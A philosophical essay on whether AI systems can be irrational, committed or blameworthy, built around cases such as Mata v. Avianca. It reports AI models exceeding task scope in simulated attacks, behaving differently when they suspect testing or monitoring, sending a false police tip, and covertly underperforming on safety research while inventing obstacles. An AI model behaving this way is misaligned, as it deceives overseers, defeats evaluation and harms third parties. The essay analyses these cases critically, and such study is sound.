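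Gottlieb and colleagues identify an association by how it can be removed. Someone who has been sick after eating poisoned fish may feel ill whenever she smells fish, and knowing that the poison was to blame does not help. Her reaction will fade only if she smells fish many times without being sick, or comes to connect the smell with something pleasant. They think that training changes a language model in the same two ways. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" stops doing so after it has read enough sentences in which other words follow "sleep", and a model that insults its users stops after enough low ratings.

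Conversation seems different, because a model that treats Baltimore as the capital of Texas will probably correct itself at once if a user writes that Baltimore is not in Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues reply to this point.

1. A consideration can be someone's reason for changing her mind only if she believes it.
2. A language model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights.
3. The weights do not change during a conversation.
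4. So a model cannot come to believe what a user tells it in a conversation.
5. So what the user tells it cannot be its reason for changing its answer.

Step 2 is the weak point. Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers for it, but Chalmers places only standing beliefs in the weights. He allows that active judgements may be in the activations, which change with every word. If a doctor hears that the laboratory swapped two samples and immediately cancels a prescription, the swap is her reason for cancelling, even if a memory disorder makes her forget the conversation an hour later. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, the models' estimates shifted with the reasoning they had just written while their weights stayed the same, which suggests that something very like a degree of belief can change during a conversation. A language agent can also keep what it learns by writing it in a file.

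Gottlieb and colleagues grant that some of what happens in a conversation does not look much like association. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model will match 4 with 9, apparently by working out the rule that produced the others. Still, their argument shows that an objection has only a local effect. A user who corrects a model about Baltimore does not change its standing beliefs, so the next user may have to correct it again.

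Experiments could test whether objections change what models do, and whether only good objections have this effect. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks come close to doing this. The testers gave the model a task with a limited scope and watched whether it would attack targets outside that scope. Financial Express reports that it completed a simulated attack on third-party software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often identified the limits of its task in its reasoning but went beyond them anyway. It went beyond them much less when the testers told it that anything they had not listed was out of scope.

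In the first finding, the model plainly failed to act on a consideration it had stated, but people do this too. The second finding is more encouraging, because stating the limits more clearly changed what the model did as well as what it wrote. However, the testers gave it an instruction rather than an argument, and a system that had simply learned to obey would have responded in the same way, without considering whether the limits were reasonable.

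Models that suspect they are being tested complicate any experiment of this kind. In 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI has found that its agents write much less reasoning when they learn they are being monitored. Crediting the models with beliefs about their situation makes these responses easy to predict, which supports Smolin and Wilder's approach. The responses also mean that a model might give way to an objection because it expects a tester to be checking whether it will.

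A better experiment would present the model with objections that differ only in whether they are good reasons to stop. Someone with no authority over the model might point out mid-task that a server it is about to attack belongs to a hospital outside the agreed scope. In other runs, the same person might object just as firmly that the server's name contains too many vowels. The model would have to stop in the first case and continue in the second, with no reason to think it was being tested.

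## Judging artificial systems

Suppose an AI agent attacks a hospital's server after somebody has told it that the hospital is out of bounds. People might say that the agent got something wrong, that it failed, that it was irrational or that it is to blame. These judgments differ, and one can accept some of them about an AI system while rejecting others:

- The output was wrong. A statement was false, or an action did not suit the situation.
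- The system failed at what people built or trained it to do.
- The system was unjustified or irrational, because it believed or chose something without good enough reason.
- The system is to blame, so it makes sense to resent what it did and demand that it explain itself and do better.

A translation program that correctly translates a false French sentence into English produces a false statement without making a mistake.

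### What each position allows

Almost everyone in this debate can say that an output is wrong, whatever produced it, as even a thermometer reading can be, and that a system has failed. But with a language model, it is often unclear what standard to judge failure by. Millikan holds that artefacts get their functions from human purposes, so a model whose developers meant it to be truthful fails when it makes something up. But training also works a little like natural selection, because it favours changes that raise a model's score. If people gave high scores to answers that flattered them, then training favoured flattering falsehoods, whatever the developers wanted.

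The positions diverge over whether a system can be irrational or to blame.

| Position | When a system is unjustified or irrational | What blame requires |
|---|---|---|
| Leite | It can make things its reasons by committing itself to them, and its reasons are bad | An ability to change its beliefs by deliberating is enough |
| Levi | Its beliefs or choices violate its commitments | At least some control over what it commits itself to |
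| Brandom | It makes claims to which it is not entitled | At least that others can sensibly ask it for reasons |
| Reliabilism | Its beliefs come from an unreliable process | The theory leaves this open |
| Smithies | Its beliefs would not survive ideal reflection | An ability to reflect and respond to demands |
| Dennett | It departs from what its beliefs and desires make rational | His theory of belief leaves this open |

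On any of these views, a thermostat can be wrong or faulty, but hardly irrational. Dennett could call a chess computer's blunder irrational, but Brandom could not, because the computer makes no claims. Even people who agree about justification disagree about language models. A reliabilist who thinks that models have beliefs can call some of those beliefs unjustified, but a reliabilist who accepts Davidson's view of what believers must be like may think that models have no beliefs to assess.

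A system usually has to meet more conditions to be blameworthy than to be irrational. List, for instance, thinks a system can have free will without being morally responsible, because responsibility also requires moral thought.

### Invented court cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. When the airline asked a court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late, one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the federal judge Kevin Castel found that the reply cited court decisions that ChatGPT had fabricated. One, "Varghese", began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and its docket number belonged to an unrelated case.

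The output was plainly wrong. Some of the decisions cited within "Varghese" do not exist. Others are real and correctly named and numbered, but do not contain the quoted words or do not support the point they are cited for.

Being wrong is still different from being unwarranted. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, define a hallucination by its lack of support rather than its falsity. For a user in situation *h*, they compare the claims that the user would take from a model's answer, P_AI(*h*), with the claims that an idealised person could draw from reliable sources, P_human(*h*). The answer is free of hallucination if

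P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

which means that reliable sources would support every claim in it. If ChatGPT had guessed how many passengers were on Mata's flight, and no reliable source gave the number, the guess would be a hallucination even if it happened to be correct. Conversely, a model that faithfully repeated a mistaken law report would be wrong without hallucinating, much like the doctor whose laboratory swapped two samples. This definition assesses the support for an output, so even someone who thinks that ChatGPT believes nothing can use it.

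Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, denies that ChatGPT malfunctioned. She says its design made it produce a likely, confident and well-formatted answer. Training may have favoured such an answer, but if the developers also meant ChatGPT to give true ones, it failed by that standard.

Sarma also says that the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. A person who gave that answer would be lying or badly mistaken. If ChatGPT believed that "Varghese" was real, a reliabilist would call the belief unjustified, because the same process had produced so many fake cases. But the answer is poor evidence that ChatGPT believed anything, because a system with no view about "Varghese" could have produced the same words.

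Castel could decide what to do about the lawyers without settling this question. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Schwartz had searched for the full text of "Varghese" and failed to find it, yet he testified that he never thought the case could be made up. His failed search was evidence that ChatGPT was unreliable, comparable to the evidence that led three- and four-year-olds in Koenig's experiment to stop trusting an adult who called a shoe a ball.

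Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after the airline questioned the cases, or after he ordered them to produce copies. Instead they defended the cases until late May. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 sanction, for which their firm was jointly liable. He thus judged them largely by how they responded to a challenge, as answerability would lead one to expect. ChatGPT had also answered that the cases were real when challenged, but Castel penalized only the lawyers and their firm.

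### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, from October 2026, reports that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, they worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, from the same month, covers a July incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

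The tip was wrong because it was false. Whether Haiku failed depends on the standard we judge it by. If its instructions were to complete and submit online forms, it may have followed them exactly and still done something nobody at Anthropic wanted.

To decide whether Haiku was unjustified, we would need to know what it took the website to be, and the false tip alone does not show this. If Haiku treated the site as part of a simulation, sending the tip would be like an actor reporting a murder over a stage telephone, and any fault would lie in its reasons for thinking the site was simulated. If the rest of its behaviour showed that it took the site to be real, someone who credits it with beliefs could accuse it of lying to the police.

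The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. That criticism applies to Anthropic whatever Haiku believed, because the company could have monitored its tests more closely. Anthropic could also respond to the problem, and did so by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Safety research that went badly

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, describes a case that is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when testers presented the work as research on making AI more capable, but about 10 per cent on matched tasks presented as safety research. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without disclosing that it was doing worse work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between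 the two kinds of task.

The model reported obstacles that did not exist, so some of its output was false. It also failed by OpenAI's standard. It did better on matched tasks, so lack of skill does not explain the gap. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward some outputs over others. Training may therefore have favoured the behaviour or produced it as a side effect, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

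It is less clear that the model was irrational. Its poorer work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved projects such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The same doubts might have given a human researcher good reason to turn down the work, but they would not have given her good reason to do it badly and keep quiet.

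This comparison assumes that the doubts were the model's reasons, which an association between doubts and poor work does not establish. Researchers could test the assumption by answering a doubt, for instance by showing the model that the monitor protects nobody, and seeing whether its work improves. If the word "safety" alone made its work worse whatever anyone said, the model would be more like the man conditioned to put coins in pencil sharpeners.

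Whether to blame the model depends on whether it can respond to a demand for openness, but OpenAI can retrain it either way. The company's staff can also be asked why its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, regardless of what they conclude about the model.

### Can optimisation produce a system governed by norms?

Sarma would deny that GPT-6 Astra was unjustified or to blame. She argues that a language model trained on human ratings cannot be governed by norms at all, however capable it becomes. On her account, a system governed by norms must meet two conditions:

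- **Incommensurability.** It treats certain limits as fixed rather than as considerations to trade against others.
- **Apophatic responsiveness.** When something threatens one of these limits, an alarm stops what the system is doing, without the system having to infer that it should stop.

She uses a regress to argue that a system needs an alarm. If its reasoning has gone wrong, it cannot rely on the same reasoning to detect the fault. A separate monitor that also worked by reasoning would need another monitor to check it, and so on. Something outside the reasoning therefore has to interrupt it, as pain makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove or a watchdog timer resets a frozen computer.

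Her argument about language models then runs as follows.

1. A system governed by norms meets both conditions.
2. A system whose every step maximises a single objective meets neither.
3. Every step of a language model trained on human ratings maximises a single objective.
4. So no such model is governed by norms.

Sarma illustrates step 2 with a system that gives accuracy 100 points and pleasing the user usually 10. If a false answer would please the user enough to score 101 points, the system gives it. The system also cannot simply stop, because stopping is itself a scored option.

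Step 1 is very demanding. A strict utilitarian recognises no fixed limits of this kind, because she thinks any rule may give way if enough is at stake. Under Sarma's conditions, she would apparently count as an instrument rather than an agent, even if she thought hard about what she ought to do and acted on her conclusions.

Step 3 confuses how a model is trained with how it runs. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected score. When somebody uses the model, the weights usually stay fixed and nothing needs to calculate that score. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a program picks one, often partly at random.

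A program that always picks the most likely word is still not maximising the human ratings, and it may not find the most likely sentence. Suppose the network gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4, and the most likely continuation has probability 0.5 after "the" and 0.9 after "a". Picking the most likely option each time produces a sentence with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, but starting with "a" would have produced one with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Some systems generate several answers, score them and return the highest-scoring one, and step 3 is closer to the truth about those systems.

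Sarma could say that training has still made the model serve a single objective, but she rejects the same argument about people. Natural selection shaped people by their reproductive success, but she replies that it produced mechanisms that work in their own ways and are not directed at fitness from moment to moment. Some of these mechanisms let people override their impulses. The pain reflex, Sarma's example of an alarm, is also a product of natural selection. A trained network could likewise contain mechanisms that are not directed at the score that shaped them.

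She also argues that the model must be willing to trade its values against each other because training has to combine them all into a single number, but this does not follow. An engineer might choose between lift designs using a single score in which a lower price can make up for less safety, and pick one with a brake that grips whenever the cable snaps, regardless of price.

Sarma's evidence from actual failures is better than her proof. Cleverly worded prompts, called jailbreaks, can get models to do things they normally refuse, which suggests that no fixed limit lay behind the refusals. But people also give way under pressure. Sarma says that an executive who chases earnings past a moral limit still has the capacity to stop and is failing to use it. She needs a way to tell an unused capacity from a missing one, yet she holds that observers can establish only that the capacity is absent.

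Sarma does not count a separate filter that blocks harmful answers, because it controls the model from outside. But the agents in Smallville consisted of a language model and a surrounding program, and such an agent could include a filter. Sarma leaves open whether a system that combines optimisation with other components could meet her conditions.

### Commitments that hold under pressure

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, treats commitment as a matter of degree. One vegan might eat meat to avoid offending a host, and another only if starving on a desert island. Both are committed to avoiding meat, but the second more strongly. On this account, one commitment is stronger than another if everything that would break it would also break the other, but not the reverse. If one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to politeness,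 neither commitment is stronger.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system has a commitment if and only if it has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity. This is the capacity to keep doing as well as it can when its limits change, by switching strategy when necessary. A chess program that looks five moves ahead may use an excellent rule of thumb. If its engineers let it look fifty moves ahead and it keeps using the same rule when a better one is available, it lacks this capacity in that respect.

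Researchers can test for the capacity without finding out what a system believes. Fleig-Goldstein's examples involve old models. When a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 was 7, it might apologise and agree, whereas GPT-4 still answered 6. When asked for a room without an elephant, some image generators drew one, apologised when someone pointed it out, and drew another. He concludes that language models have real but limited commitments, quite unlike human ones.

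He also judges a failure by its cause. A driver who misses a speed limit sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If she repeatedly drives drunk, she should lose it. Fleig-Goldstein thinks the main difference is whether the agent could reasonably overcome the limitation that caused the failure. A system that cannot improve enough is incompetent rather than blameworthy. On this view, if a chatbot kept describing fake cases as real whatever evidence it was given, people should stop using it rather than resent it.

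Fleig-Goldstein's account suggests a way to test whether GPT-6 Astra is weakly committed to helping with research, or firmly committed to helping unless the work seems wrong. A starving vegan may eat meat from weakness, or because she always thought survival was an exception. Fleig-Goldstein says more willpower would change what she did only in the first case. Similarly, if Astra's commitment is weak, making the safety tasks easier should narrow the gap. If it makes an exception for work that seems wrong, only removing its ethical doubts should narrow it, though neither explanation would excuse Astra's silence.

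The claim that this capacity is sufficient for commitment is less convincing. Fleig-Goldstein imagines a smart toaster that still manages to make toast when someone unplugs it, fetches bread if it has none and orders more when the bread box is empty. He accepts that it is committed to making toast, and that even a stream flowing around an obstacle might have a weak commitment to reaching lower ground. But a stream that stops at a dam has broken no obligation. He begins with Akeel Bilgrami's view that a committed person must be ready to criticise herself, or to accept criticism, when she falls short, and neither the toaster nor the stream can do this.

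Fleig-Goldstein replies that weak commitments of this kind do not make a system responsible. That is sensible, but the capacity may then show only how persistently a system pursues a goal, not whether it holds itself to a norm. That persistence still matters to anyone who relies on the system. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, goes further and says that behavioural tests miss what matters. He thinks that an agent must act intentionally, understand the norms that apply to it and bear the consequences of its actions, and that no current AI system does so. He proposes evaluating how systems use their knowledge to make decisions. This test would rule out the stream, but a more capable AI system might pass it.

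### Standing among speakers

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no test of ability could show that a model has commitments. He relies on Brandom's account of conversation as scorekeeping. To have commitments, something must occupy a position in this practice, where others can challenge it, impose sanctions on it and withdraw its entitlements. Fenoglio thinks that language models have no such position, for these reasons:

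- Only people enforce the standards by which an output counts as correct.
- Only people are accountable when somebody acts on an output.
- An output has no standing in a conversation unless people take it up.

A model's answer can therefore be wrong without being the model's mistake. In Mata v. Avianca, ChatGPT only produced the text about "Varghese", a case that did not exist. The lawyers became committed to its existence when they cited it in court.

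This explains the court's treatment of the lawyers well, but it fits newer systems less well because models now check one another's work. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, looked for violations in GPT-6 Astra's records. One model could reject another's output before any person saw it. Fenoglio could reply that the checker only applies standards that people gave it, but children also begin by applying standards that adults gave them.

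Fenoglio says that his conditions hold however capable a model becomes, but the parrot behind the curtain makes this doubtful. The parrot acquired no commitments by being mistaken for a shop assistant, so a speaker's own abilities must also matter, and a more capable model may have more of them. Brandom's approach does not have to exclude machines. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) note in *Artificial Persons* that Simonelli has since defended a related account on which an AI system could understand concepts without being conscious.

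Fenoglio leaves open whether AI systems could gain standing in future institutions, so his argument is best understood as a description of present practice. Nobody can yet strike a chatbot off a professional register, and a better test score would not change that. It might become possible if the practice changed and the system had the abilities the practice required.

### Persons without feelings

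Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that an AI system could in principle become a person in the political philosopher John Rawls's sense. For Rawls, a person has two moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act on them for their own sake. The second is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which is a view of what matters in her life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. For example, Rawls would say that an artist who cares more about her work than about her own happiness still has a conception of the good.

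They link these powers to the exchange of reasons. Someone with a sense of justice can offer others a justification that they could reasonably accept. Someone with a conception of the good has ends that others might help or hinder, so they may owe her a justification too. This view resembles the deliberation requirement because it makes a person's standing depend on giving and receiving reasons, but it does not reserve that standing for human beings.

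It is difficult to tell whether a system acts from a principle or merely in line with it. Rawls worried about citizens who obey fair rules only while it suits them and would stop if they gained enough power. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar infer that what matters is how reliably someone follows the rules when circumstances change. They suggest putting an AI system in a simulated democracy and testing whether it applies the same principles in the majority as in the minority. They acknowledge that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently.

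Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that a component that intercepts an agent's forbidden proposals could play part of the role that motives play in people. But if a guard stops a man every time he is about to steal, the man reliably takes nothing and still has no sense of justice. A system that rejects a proposal because it would be unfair is a better candidate for having one. To identify such a system, one would have to find out whether the unfairness guided its choice. They hope that methods for looking inside neural networks will help with this.

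They deny that any current system has the two powers, and they do not expect future systems to acquire them unless developers deliberately build them in. One obstacle is that Rawls thought of people as exercising these powers over a whole life, while a single run of a language model may last only a few minutes. The run of Haiku that produced the false tip in July had presumably ended long before the police objected in the autumn, so it could not have responded to them even if it had been answerable in principle.

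### Liability without beliefs

Courts can assign liability without first settling these questions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates moral agency, which depends on an agent's intentions and motives, from legal agency, which is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. A newborn has legal rights but cannot sign a contract. A corporation can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, even though philosophers disagree about whether corporations have minds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, for example, deny that Microsoft has beliefs, but Microsoft is still legally responsible for its debts.

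Fourie considers it controversial but conceptually possible to give an individual AI system legal agency. Often there is no need, because a person or company is clearly responsible. But tracing an action to someone can be difficult. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell him his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits to authorising the connection.

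Arbel and colleagues say that the law must first be able to connect every AI action to a person or company, which they call thin identification. They doubt this will be enough, because owners cannot supervise everything their agents do, so they also want the law to penalise AI systems directly. To do that, the law must pick out stable entities with coherent goals, which they call thick identification. Otherwise, the penalty may fall on the wrong entity.

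The proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", a company owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems. It could hold money and computing power, and any act in its name would need a secure digital certificate. The AI systems would need those resources to achieve their goals, so the risk of losing them in a lawsuit should make the systems more careful. The owners could still be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

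Arbel and colleagues stress that none of this depends on whether AI systems are conscious. But a fine deters a system only if the prospect of paying changes what it does, and Dennett would probably count such a change as evidence of something like beliefs and desires. Compensation doesn't require even that, since a victim can collect damages from a company's account whatever its software is like. Neither deterring a system nor making its owner pay implies that the system deserves blame.

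People also remain answerable for how they use these systems. Sarma describes a lawsuit against UnitedHealth in which plaintiffs allege that the insurer used an algorithm to deny claims for care and override doctors' assessments. She argues that someone with relevant expertise must check every AI output that matters, and warns that this becomes a formality if employers demand that people check too much too quickly. Her proof that models cannot follow norms may fail, but her advice doesn't depend on it, because a model that could follow norms might still get a citation wrong.

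A person also cannot escape responsibility by leaving the AI to somebody else. Schwartz used ChatGPT, while LoDuca checked the court filing for style and grammar and trusted his colleague of more than twenty-five years to have got the law right. LoDuca signed it without reading any of the cases, and Castel sanctioned him too.
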